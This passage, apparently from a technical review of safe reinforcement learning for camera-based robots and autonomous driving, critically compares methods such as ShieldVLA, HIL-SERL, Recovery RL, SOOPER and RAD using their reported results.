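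They then tested whether the scores rise before a collision. For every step without contact, they checked whether contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps take 1.6 seconds). They then measured how often a step followed by contact scored higher than one that was not, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. Across 96 combinations of score, policy and time span, the results ranged from 15 to 50 per cent, so the scores were usually lower before a collision. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 51 to 61 per cent. They ran this test only on the racing task, and the result may not carry over to MetaDrive.

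*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), which cites this paper, argues that such a score measures the set of sentences it uses (its caption bank) rather than the hazard.

### The same method in June and September

Three months earlier, in *Seeing Before Colliding*, the same two researchers, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), had presented the method as able to anticipate danger. They showed a single drive in which the danger score rose several steps before the cost, and reported that the multiplier climbed faster with the danger term than without it. The September analysis does not support either result as a general finding.

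The driving results changed too. The table shows the *catastrophe rate*, the percentage of episodes whose cost exceeded 100, four times the budget. Bullet is a second simulator, in which a car has to reach a goal among hazards.

| Setting | June, PPO-Lagrangian | June, with CLIP | September, PPO-Lagrangian | September, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 30 | 35 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 41 | 26 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
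| MetaDrive Hard | 33 | 31 | 31.6 | 19.4 |
| Bullet | 7.5 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

In June, the clear improvement was on Medium. The paper attributed this to merging traffic, which gives CLIP several steps of warning. In September, the clear improvement was on Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest maps, and Medium showed no detectable change.

Part of the reason is how the simulator picks its test roads. The June paper enlarged the scenario pool to 10,000, tested on numbers from 10,000 upwards, and called those test scenarios held out. But MetaDrive divides the requested number by the pool size and uses the remainder, so scenario 10,007 is scenario 7, which is in the training pool. The September paper acknowledges this and calls its results in-distribution. It also fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for every episode, because a reused one carried over information from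 earlier drives. The two evaluations also differ in their trained policies and number of runs, so no single change explains the reversal.

Another correction concerns the racing task. The June paper reported that the method earned a return of about 32 at a cost within budget, but nearly all of that return was CLIP's own bonus. Without the bonus, the policies earned 0.06, and none of the methods tested in September completed any of the track's seven stages. The cost in this task mostly rose with the distance driven.

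The 95 per cent interval for the improvement on Hard, a reduction of 3 to 22 percentage points, excludes zero, and nine of ten matched training runs had fewer catastrophes with CLIP. However, 28.6 per cent of the CLIP policies' episodes had no cost and almost no return, against 5.2 per cent without CLIP, so some of the safety may come from cars that hardly drove. Repeating the training with the same settings also changed the catastrophe rate by 11.5 points on the four Hard seeds that both sets of runs shared, nearly as much as the improvement. Tetteh and Fleming have no explanation for the increase on Easy.

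### A driving reward without a collision penalty

CLIP compares one image with fixed sentences, which works poorly for situations such as a pedestrian about to step off a kerb. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger vision-language model to write the sentence instead. During training in the CARLA simulator, an object detector checks each camera frame for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal. When it finds one, the larger model receives the last few frames and describes the risk, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. CLIP then scores the frame against that description. A second CLIP score compares an overhead map with two fixed sentences about car accidents.

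The combined score sets a target speed. At a score of 0.5, the target is half the car's top speed, and a car still travelling at top speed earns half the speed reward. The speed reward is then multiplied by factors for lane position, heading and steadiness. These models run only during training. The finished policy drives from an overhead map that the simulator draws from exact scene data, not from camera images.

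Most driving rewards also subtract a large penalty for each collision. Huang and colleagues removed this penalty to test whether the image scores alone could teach caution. An episode continued if the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist but ended if it hit another vehicle, which still discourages vehicle collisions because the car can't earn any more reward. The researchers compared the method with VLM-RL (their earlier version, which uses only fixed sentences) and ChatScene-PPO, which has a hand-written reward for smooth driving.

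| Measure | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late training: episodes with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit, % | 32.7 | 33.7 | 27.3 |
| Late training: episodes with a vehicle collision, % | 81.3 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| Late training: metres driven per episode | 1,390 | 1,024 | 865 |
| Test: routes completed, % | 47 | 40 | 50 |
| Test: collisions per drive | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
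| Test: speed at impact, km/h | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

The results don't fully support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the scores alone teach a car to anticipate danger. The car still hit someone in more than a quarter of its late training episodes. It hit people in 19 per cent fewer episodes than VLM-RL, but it also drove 16 per cent less distance per episode, which accounts for most of the difference. ChatScene-PPO, which uses no image scores, did best after adjusting for distance.

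The low impact speed is more encouraging, because a car rewarded for slowing near people should be moving slowly when it hits something. But it is based on only about six collisions, at 0.20 per drive over 30 drives (three training runs on ten test routes). With the penalty restored, the policy completed 57 per cent of routes in its training town and an average of 5.8 per cent in four other towns.

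### ShieldVLA's weighted rubric

Tayal and Nambi split the judgement into narrow questions and correct the answers against what happened. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, scores every frame from 0 to 1 on each question in a *rubric*. The table shows the rubric for the wheeled robot, with made-up scores for a frame where a chair is fairly close and slightly to one side.

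| Question | Weight | Example score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Is the robot heading towards it? | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Is the robot touching it? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| How much of it is hidden from view? | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| How little room is left to manoeuvre? | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The total, 7.8 out of 19, is the frame's severity $\rho$. To find out which severities are dangerous, the method fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to recorded episodes, each labeled only with whether anything unsafe happened.

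$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+b)}}, \qquad l = -(a\rho + b).$$

Reachability analysis uses $l$ as its margin function. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -5$, the example frame has a margin of 1.1, and a frame with a severity of 12 has a margin of −1.

The labels are crude because every frame inherits its episode's label. If a robot crosses an open room for 90 steps and then hits a chair, all the frames count as unsafe, including those from the open room. The resulting scores were close to chance for frames shortly before contact, where an unsafe frame scored worse than a safe one 51 per cent of the time. Tayal and Nambi then gave a larger model pairs of frames that the scores had ranked in the wrong order and had it propose new questions. Adding two of these questions raised the figure to 61 per cent.

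For two household tasks, the rubric was adapted to SafeVLA's five kinds of hazard. At the start of the published prompt, the model is told that the simulator has already detected a collision, and it is then asked how severe the collision is. This is an odd way to get early warnings, since the collision has already happened, and a camera on a physical robot could not provide the simulator's collision signal.

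### A gate instead of a penalty

A safety critic learns from these margins using the same safety Bellman equation as the latent filters. It learns from the robot's own steps in the simulator, without a world model, so the robot collides during training. On the continuous-control tasks, the critic estimates how safe the robot will remain if it keeps following its current policy. This is a stricter test than classical reachability, which assumes the robot takes the best evasive action.

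The critic then decides which of two lessons the policy gets from each step:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \text{the usual reward loss} & \text{if } Q(o,\bar a) > \delta, \\ -\beta\, Q(o,\bar a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\bar a$ the policy's average action, $Q$ the critic's safety value and $\delta$ a small threshold. On open floor, training optimizes only the task objective. Beside an obstacle, it drops that objective and shifts the action towards a higher safety value. Unlike a Lagrangian method, it therefore can't trade safety for reward in the states the gate flags. The weight $\beta$ still rises when cost exceeds a budget, as a Lagrange multiplier does, but it applies only in those states. Despite the method's name, no shield runs on the finished robot.

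Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks: steering a car around obstacles, driving the wheeled robot to a coloured ball, finding and fetching objects in a house, and reaching past a cylinder with a Franka arm. Each cell gives the safe success rate over 200 episodes, followed by the mean cost.

| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8%, cost 45.7 | 22%, cost 2.66 | 32%, cost 1.30 |
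| Wheeled robot | 30%, cost 22.2 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
| Find an object | 45%, cost 13.2 | 59%, cost 1.82 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
| Fetch an object | 15%, cost 14.1 | 34%, cost 8.98 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
| Franka arm | 10%, cost 45.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.50 |

ShieldVLA beat SafeVLA on both measures in every task, but it still failed or broke a safety rule in 32 to 68 per cent of episodes. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57 per cent, but the figures above give 47 per cent. The average is 57 per cent only if the car's cost was zero, as in the paper's text, but the table lists a nonzero cost. Better labels would not have helped the car much, since a version trained on exact distances reached only 38 per cent.

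The policy also held up better than SafeVLA's when the researchers changed colours and lighting. They attribute this to the critic becoming more cautious in unfamiliar conditions and the gate reacting earlier. But neither the critic nor the gate operates after training, so something else must explain the result.

### Do the graded labels and the gate both matter?

One ablation replaced the rubric's margin with a binary label (+1 for no collision, −5 for a collision) and kept the critic and the gate.

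| Task | Binary label | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 31%, cost 2.80 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
| Find an object | 65%, cost 1.60 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
| Fetch an object | 60%, cost 7.14 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
| Franka arm | 25%, cost 1.20 | 45%, cost 3.50 |

The rubric gave higher success than binary labels on the wheeled robot and the Franka arm, but at between two and three times the cost. On fetching, binary labels gave higher success and higher cost. The two gave similar results on finding an object.

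The wheeled robot's settings may explain why binary labels made it timid. If the policy is going to hit something in $k$ steps, an accurate critic with a discount of 0.95 gives a value of $1 - 6 \times 0.95^k$, which is below the gate's threshold of 0.1 for any $k$ up to 36. The reward therefore switches off up to 3.6 seconds before the collision, when a robot at top speed is still 3.6 metres away in an arena 6.4 metres wide. A critic trained on collision flags can thus give plenty of warning, but the discount and the size of the penalty determine how early it comes, regardless of what the obstacle looks like.

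The other ablation, run only on the wheeled robot, replaced the gate with an ordinary penalty and kept the critic and the rubric. Safe success fell from 54 to 33 per cent, and cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80. On the same task, SafeVLA had a safe success rate of 34 per cent and a cost of 14.6. These results suggest that the gate accounts for the extra successes over SafeVLA, while the critic and its labels account for most of the drop in cost.

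All five tasks ran in simulators. Tayal and Nambi expect that a physical robot would require recalibrating the rubric and setting a new threshold for the gate. Recalibrating requires recorded episodes in which something went wrong, and the wheeled robot's recordings had a violation rate of about 41 per cent.

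## How can a real robot learn by trial without doing damage?

Most of the methods so far do the dangerous part of learning in a simulator or, as in *SafeDojo*, in a video model. Neither reproduces exactly how a memory card tilts and jams in its slot, so some researchers let the robot practise with real objects. Mistakes then have consequences beyond a low score. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a milk carton out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, it can't practise again until a person has wiped up the milk and put the carton back.

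### A person and a springy arm

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms entirely on real hardware to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf and flip objects in a pan. The policy in their system, HIL-SERL, receives camera images of 128 by 128 pixels and readings from the arm's own sensors.

The operator first steers the arm by hand to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes about five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, the operator holds a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the gripper in all directions. When the policy gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over for a few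 steps, then returns control to the policy.

The program keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for practice, and draws half of each training batch from each. It puts the operator's corrections in both stores and the policy's own steps only in the practice store. Suppose there are 3,000 demonstration steps and 20,000 practice steps, and the operator controlled 1,000 of the practice steps. The corrections are then 5 per cent of the practice steps but, on average, 15 per cent of each training batch. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because they make the critic overestimate how well the policy is doing.

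The table shows success rates in per cent over 100 trials. The version without corrections had 200 demonstrations to learn from.

| Task | Training time | Imitation only | HIL-SERL without corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29 | 48 | 100 |
| Fit a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41 | 0 | 100 |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46 | 100 | 100 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, though the true failure rate on each task could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, except for fitting a timing belt, which took 6. In Luo and colleagues' learning curves, the share of steps under the operator's control fell to zero by the end of training.

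This training has no cost function for harm, no cost budget and no safety critic, so safety depends on the operator and the arm's low-level controller. For tasks with contact, the controller acts like a spring between the gripper and the policy's target position. The force grows with the distance between them, and the controller caps that distance. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a cap of 1 centimetre, the steady push can't exceed about 10 newtons, the weight of a litre of milk, however wrong the command is. The controller also rejects any target outside a box around the task.

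Both limits need only the arm's joint sensors, so a hidden object or a bad image doesn't weaken them. But 10 newtons is enough to topple a glass inside the box. The operator has to prevent that, and if the gripper moves at 20 centimetres per second and the operator needs half a second to react, it travels 10 centimetres before the operator responds. Luo and colleagues used no live corrections in a task where the robot knocks a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, because nobody could make them in time. Their evidence that practice did no damage is a video in which a computer boots after the robot has assembled its motherboard.

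### What the successors measured

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence applied practice and corrections to a large VLA. The robots attempt a task, sometimes with an operator stepping in to correct them, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A second network learns from these labels to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. The program uses these estimates to tag each recorded action as better or worse than expected, but it tags every human correction as better. The VLA trains on all the data with the tag as an extra input, then runs with the tag set to "better".

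The robots practiced folding cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections. Practice more than doubled the number of both espressos and varied laundry items they finished per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Amin and colleagues measured success and speed. An attempt at an espresso fails if the robot spills the coffee, drops the filter holder or takes more than 200 seconds, so the success rate doesn't show how often the robot spilled. The way the robots practise provides some protection against damage, because they start from a policy that is already competent, try few random actions, and keep the policy fixed between rounds of training.

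In several later systems, the "constraint" is not a limit on harm. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the policy close to the operator's corrections. The constraint is stricter in some states than in others because operators' skill varies by state. *BEE* (2026) similarly adjusts how closely the policy must follow the operator in each direction of movement. If the operator always lines up a plug in the same way but pushes it in at varying speeds, the policy must copy the alignment but can improve the speed. *BEE* averaged 91.2 per cent success on three real tasks and a simulated one, against 57.5 per cent for a rival method, and needed the least human intervention on the real tasks.

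*ReF-HIL* (2026) also reports success, intervention and efficiency on five real tasks. The intervention rate is a poor substitute for a count of accidents, because it falls both when the robot makes fewer mistakes and when the operator lets more of them happen. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a network to do part of the operator's work, but acknowledges that a person is still needed for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures, the ones a safety system most needs to handle.

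### A separate policy for recovery

*Recovery RL* gives the operator's job to a second policy. The task policy maximises reward and ignores harm, while the recovery policy only tries to avoid it. A safety critic decides which one acts. It learns, initially from recordings of deliberate violations, to estimate

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

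where $c_t$ is 1 in a state of violation and 0 otherwise. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, a certain collision 3 steps ahead gives a risk of 0.73, and one 20 steps ahead gives 0.12. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over 11 steps before the collision.

Suppose the task policy proposes pushing through a glass and the recovery policy backs the arm away instead. *Recovery RL* records the proposed push with the result of backing away, so the task policy learns that such a push makes no progress. If it recorded only the backward movement, nothing would lower the score of the push, and the task policy might keep proposing it.

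Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this on a da Vinci surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using images from an overhead camera. The method's ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method. This is one of the few experiments in which a real robot explored from images with an automatic safeguard, though the safeguard is not guaranteed to prevent violations when the critic is learned.

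*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) updates the idea for robots that already have a policy learned from demonstrations. Its method, FARL, trains a world model on recorded successes and failures to predict violations a few steps ahead. A recovery policy, trained on recorded recoveries, takes over when the predicted risk is too high. Both stay fixed during practice because failure data are too scarce to keep improving the recovery policy. On a real Franka arm that pushed fragile objects, avoided a moving obstacle and played a kind of football, FARL cut the failures that needed a person to step in by 73.1 per cent and raised performance by 11.3 per cent on average.

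FARL records the recovery action itself, as HIL-SERL records the operator's action. Li and colleagues prove that this improves learning if safe actions have a higher expected advantage than risky ones. This condition is plausible for an arm that has to stop when it breaks something, but false for the car in the first section, which earns more on average by speeding past parked vans. A recovery policy would rightly lower that car's reward.

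### Does a filter hold back learning?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can correct the policy throughout training without reducing the policy's eventual performance on the task, provided the filter is permissive enough.

The car approaching a wall shows why. With three free cells and a speed of 2, it can brake, keep its speed or accelerate, and only accelerating makes a crash unavoidable. Suppose braking is worth 3 points in the long run and keeping the speed is worth 5. If a filter replaces "accelerate" with "keep", the three choices are worth 3, 5 and 5, so the policy can still get 5, the same as the best safe policy. With a more cautious filter that replaces both "keep" and "accelerate" with "brake", the policy can get only 3.

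A filter is permissive enough if it never changes an action that keeps the robot out of the unsafe set. Oh and colleagues call a filter with this property *perfect* if it also replaces every other action with a safe one. Writing $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter lets through, the core of the proof is

$$\max_{a}\, Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) \;=\; \max_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

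The filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones, so the best result with the filter equals the best result of any safe action. The environment and filter together are therefore an ordinary decision problem, and a learning algorithm that converges on such problems also converges here.

The same filter has to stay on after training. In the example, "accelerate" and "keep" are both worth 5 points, so the policy has no reason to prefer either and might accelerate into the wall without the filter. VLAs usually have the opposite problem, because they learn from demonstrations without a filter and run with one only when deployed. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes more diverse demonstrations to prepare them for it.

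Oh and colleagues tested the theory on Safety-Gymnasium's car in two tasks, with 40 and 72 input numbers. The inputs were distances to obstacles and readings from the car's own sensors, not images. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of evasive driving, and allowed the action only if the car reached a safe stop. The task policies trained with this filter had no violations in five runs of either task, and they earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. Another filter, which needed less computation and relied only on a learned value, allowed some violations, but fewer than the two methods without a filter.

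The zero covers only the task policy's training, which lasted 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The evasive policy had already trained for 2 million steps in the simulator. A real robot would need a filter this good before it started practicing, and the filter would need an accurate simulation of the surroundings at every step.

### Starting from a trusted policy

A robot often has a working but cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old recordings. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that lets a new policy explore as long as the cautious policy could still finish the episode within the cost budget. At each step, SOOPER adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes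 over.

Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 4 and the predicted further cost is 3. In a familiar place the penalty is 2, so the total is 9 and the new policy acts. In a less familiar place the penalty is 4, so the total is 11 and the trusted policy takes over. The penalty shrinks as the robot gathers data, so the new policy can act in more situations. It trains in a learned model, where each rollout ends when the trusted policy takes over. The new policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the trusted policy would collect from there, so it learns to avoid takeovers wherever it can safely do better.

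Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that the trusted policy is safe under every model consistent with the prior knowledge, that the real dynamics are smooth to a known degree, and that the model's uncertainty covers its errors. On a real remote-controlled race car driving around tyres, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the trusted one, and the cost stayed within the limit throughout all five runs.

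*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uncertainty penalty with many sampled models of the robot's motion. A new policy must meet a slightly tighter budget in every model. If at least one model closely matches the robot's real motion, the policy also meets the original budget on the real robot.

The number of samples this requires grows very quickly with the number of state variables. If each sample has an even chance of being close enough in any one variable, 23 samples give a 95 per cent chance that at least one is close enough in all of 3 variables. With 45 variables, the same chance requires about 100 trillion samples. Vignola and colleagues note that their bound is a worst case and that far fewer samples are enough in practice. In their simulated tests, policies checked only against the average model broke the cost limit, while those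 checked against every sample stayed within it.

Their hardware test also used a race car, with an observation of 45 numbers built from the last five measurements to compensate for delays. The test used a small group of neural networks in place of the samples, a substitution the proof doesn't cover. In three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit. The limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so it allowed bumps but restricted their total force. The method also assumes that someone resets the car after every episode.

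### When the state has to come from a camera

Both race cars got their position from a motion-capture system, which tracks them with external cameras, rather than from an onboard camera.

SOOPER also ran on images, in a simulated task where a cart must swing up a pole while staying within a marked range. The policy received three consecutive 64 by 64 pixel frames, and the dynamics model used features from a pretrained image encoder. SOOPER kept to the cost limit and came close to the best possible reward. However, three frames are enough to determine every position and speed in this task, so the experiment shows only that the method can handle images from which the state is recoverable.

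If the camera images leave out relevant information, the assumption that the true dynamics are among the plausible models can fail. With the wax on the hotplate, no model can reliably predict overheating from colour images, so adding samples doesn't help. If the networks all made the same mistake, the uncertainty penalty would be small despite the error. SOOPER also needs a record of the cost incurred so far, so with a bag of sweets, a person or a classifier has to detect each spill.

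The theorem on filtered training has a different limitation. It requires a perfect filter, and a camera image may not contain enough information for one. In the earlier example, one time in ten a vase stands in the gap between two shelves, out of the camera's view. A perfect filter would stop the robot only when the vase is there, but a filter that has only the image must either stop the robot every time or let it hit the vase one time in ten. The theorem therefore guarantees neither safety nor full reward here.

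The guarantee of safety during training still holds if the filter gets the exact state from another source, because that part of the proof covers any policy, including one that acts from images. A laboratory could put markers on the arm and the objects, run the filter on motion-capture data during training, and train the policy from camera images alone. The trained policy would still need the filter, and therefore the markers, wherever it was used.

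## Has reinforcement learning made camera-based driving safer?

A robot arm can practise on real objects if its grip is soft and an operator stands beside it, but a car can't practise near real pedestrians, so reinforcement learning for driving takes place almost entirely in simulation. Since 2025, researchers have built simulators from recordings of real roads and car parks, which let a policy practise from realistic camera images. Some of the resulting policies have fewer collisions in hard scenes, but there is much less evidence about ordinary driving.

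### One accident in a million trips

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that a penalty in the reward is a poor way to prevent rare accidents. Suppose a trip without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, and a trip with an accident has a return of $-r$ and happens with probability $p$. Accidents lower the average return by about $pr$. As with the car that sped past parked vans, the penalty has to grow as accidents become rarer, and it only starts to matter when $r$ is about $1/p$. If one trip in a million ends in an accident, $r$ has to be about a million.

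A penalty that large makes the returns extremely noisy. If we simplify by giving every harmless trip a return of 0, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = p\,r^2 - (p\,r)^2 = p(1-p)\,r^2 \;\approx\; \frac{1}{p} \quad \text{when } r = \frac{1}{p}.$$

With one accident in a million trips, the variance of the return is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, while everything else about the driving changes the return by 2 at most. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take 100 million trips, including about 100 accidents. If the training program works in batches of 10,000 trips, 99 per cent of the batches contain no accident, so they provide no information about accidents. Each of the other batches usually contains one accident, which lowers its average return by 100 and hides the effect of everything else the policy did.

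The three researchers responded by splitting the policy in two. The learned part outputs preferences, which they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go first or keep a distance from it. A hand-written planner looks for the path that best fits these preferences while obeying hard safety rules. A mistake in learning then leads to a slow or clumsy trip, but the rules still prevent a crash. However, the planner needs a list of the other road users and their positions, so it can't protect a pedestrian whom the cameras have missed, and a safety filter has the same limitation.

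Researchers who train from camera images have mostly made accidents more frequent in training instead, by selecting risky recordings or constructing dangerous scenes. If one training scene in five ends in a collision, a penalty of 5 is enough, and the variance is only 4. However, a policy trained on scenes with a pedestrian behind every parked van may learn to brake whenever it passes one.

### Why copying human drivers falls short

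Most networks that drive from camera images learn by imitating drivers, and they can score well without learning what caused the drivers' actions. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that extends the car's past motion. A car that has been slowing usually keeps slowing, so the network's predictions match recordings of a car stopping at a red light even if the network ignores the light.

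Imitation also leaves a network unprepared for its own errors. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from half a metre off course. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this problem separately from that of image quality. Replacing real images with rebuilt ones barely changed the errors in the paths that three driving networks predicted. When one of the networks drove, so that each error affected what it saw next, its prediction error became much larger, especially for predictions further ahead.

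### Roads rebuilt from recordings

To practise in closed loop, a policy needs images from places where the recording car never was. Older simulators such as CARLA draw these from hand-made models, and the pictures look artificial. *3D Gaussian splatting*, introduced in 2023, builds a scene from photographs instead. It represents the scene as a large number of blurry coloured ellipsoids, each with a position, a shape, a colour and an opacity, and adjusts them until the rendered pictures match the recorded ones. To render a new view, the program projects the ellipsoids onto the image and blends them from front to back:

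$$C = \sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i, \qquad T_i = \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of ellipsoid $i$ at that pixel, and $T_i$ is the share of light that passes through everything in front of it. If a half-opaque red ellipsoid is in front of a solid blue one, the pixel is half red and half blue.

In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulator realism matters by training the same parking method in three simulators and testing each policy in 20 attempts with a real car. All three policies succeeded in 76 to 83 per cent of simulated attempts. On the real car, the policy trained in CARLA never succeeded, the one trained on a conventional 3D surface model succeeded 9 times, and the one trained on Gaussian scenes succeeded 14 times.

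Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives look right only near the original path, so the policy can't explore freely. Most also replay other road users exactly as recorded, regardless of how the policy drives.

### RAD: reinforcement learning on risky clips

RAD's policy receives image sequences from several cameras around the car. Part of the network turns the images into an overhead map of lanes, signals and other road users, and another part keeps finer image detail. A planning head then outputs probabilities for steering and speed actions that cover the next half second.

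Gao and colleagues trained the network in three stages. They first used labels to teach it to recognise lanes and road users, and then taught it to plan by imitating human drivers, using 2,000 hours of driving. For the third stage, reinforcement learning, they selected 4,305 recorded clips with dense traffic and a high risk of collision, rebuilt each one as a Gaussian scene, and kept 337 for testing.

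In this last stage, the policy drives through a randomly chosen scene until the clip ends or one of four events stops it. Each event brings a penalty:

- The car hits a moving road user.
- The car hits a fixed obstacle.
- The car strays too far from the path that the human driver took.
- The car's heading differs too much from the human driver's.

The training program penalizes the speed action for the first event and the steering action for the other three. Because penalties come only when something goes wrong, Gao and colleagues also added hints about which way to adjust speed or steering. If the collision is ahead of the car, the program makes all slower speeds more likely at the steps leading up to it. If the collision is behind, the program makes faster speeds more likely. If the car hits a fixed obstacle on its left, the program makes steering right more likely.

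Between these updates, the program trains on human driving again so that the policy doesn't drift into unnatural habits. The table shows how the mixture affected the results on rebuilt scenes. The last column gives the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Reinforcement steps per imitation step | Collision rate, % | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9 | 0.238 |
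| 2 | 13.7 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 0.257 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 0.323 |
| Reinforcement only | 14.3 | 0.345 |

Trained with four reinforcement steps per imitation step, RAD collided in about 30 of the 337 test scenes (8.9 per cent), compared with 77 for imitation alone, a gap far too large to be chance. Gao and colleagues also report a threefold reduction, measured against the best of three earlier imitation-trained systems, which collided in 27.0 per cent of scenes. They appear to have chosen the four-to-one ratio using the same test scenes, so 8.9 per cent is probably a little too low.

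Even in scenes chosen for their danger, Gao and colleagues' policy learned little from a penalty for crashing until they added hints, based on their own knowledge, about which way to move. With the ordinary reinforcement objective but no hints, the collision rate was 24.9 per cent, no better than imitation. With the hints but without the ordinary objective, it was 18.7 per cent.

The replayed traffic may also train the policy to drive less cautiously. If the policy brakes for a pedestrian earlier than the human driver did, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and can hit the policy's car, although a real driver would have braked too. After such a collision, RAD makes the policy more likely to choose faster speeds. Gao and colleagues list the unreactive traffic as a limitation, along with poor rendering of pedestrians, low-light scenes and views the cameras never recorded. Pedestrians at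 night are therefore among the hazards the simulator reproduces worst. All of RAD's results come from rebuilt scenes.

### Choosing the best of 20 plans

RAD estimates future reward during training but does not use the estimates while driving. Model-Based Policy Adaptation (MPA) leaves an existing driving network unchanged and uses such estimates at run time to correct the network's output.

Lin and colleagues let the network drive in rebuilt scenes while they altered its planned paths by turning them up to 10 degrees, shortening them and adding noise. The simulator scored each result, and the program kept the best ones and discarded any that strayed too far from the recording to render well. They used this data to train an adapter, which proposes corrections to the network's plan, and a value model, which estimates the future reward of each corrected plan based on progress along the route,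 distance from the lane, collisions and speed. In the main tests, the adapter proposed 20 plans at each decision and the car followed the one with the highest estimate.

Lin and colleagues tested three networks with and without MPA in 70 scenes from a city that was not in the training data and 10 scenes where another road user behaves aggressively. Scores run from 0 to 100, and each cell shows the score without MPA, then with it.

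| Network | Route completed, new city | No-collision score, new city | Route completed, aggressive | No-collision score, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.3, 93.7 | 56.6, 69.5 | 11.4, 95.1 | 76.2, 76.8 |
| VAD | 45.4, 90.9 | 64.8, 71.0 | 25.4, 96.6 | 77.0, 79.8 |
| LTF | 63.3, 91.8 | 64.8, 68.3 | 35.1, 87.3 | 80.9, 72.0 |

The large gains are in route completion. This is partial evidence of safety, because a crash or a departure from the road ends the drive, so a car that covers 95 per cent of its route has avoided most serious accidents. The no-collision score improved less, and in the aggressive scenes it hardly changed or got worse. This score is hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues report that the simulator sometimes flags collisions that didn't happen, and because a car that barely moves scores very well. One simple network scored 93.5 in the aggressive scenes while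 completing 4.9 per cent of the route.

Lin and colleagues' ablations on UniAD, run without the adapter, suggest that MPA mostly taught the networks to keep moving along the route. In the new city, removing the collision part of the value model only lowered the overall driving score from 60.9 to 60.8, while removing the route part cut route completion from 91.1 to 6.9 per cent. They report that the collision part mattered more in the aggressive scenes, but there were only ten of these.

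### Parking a real car

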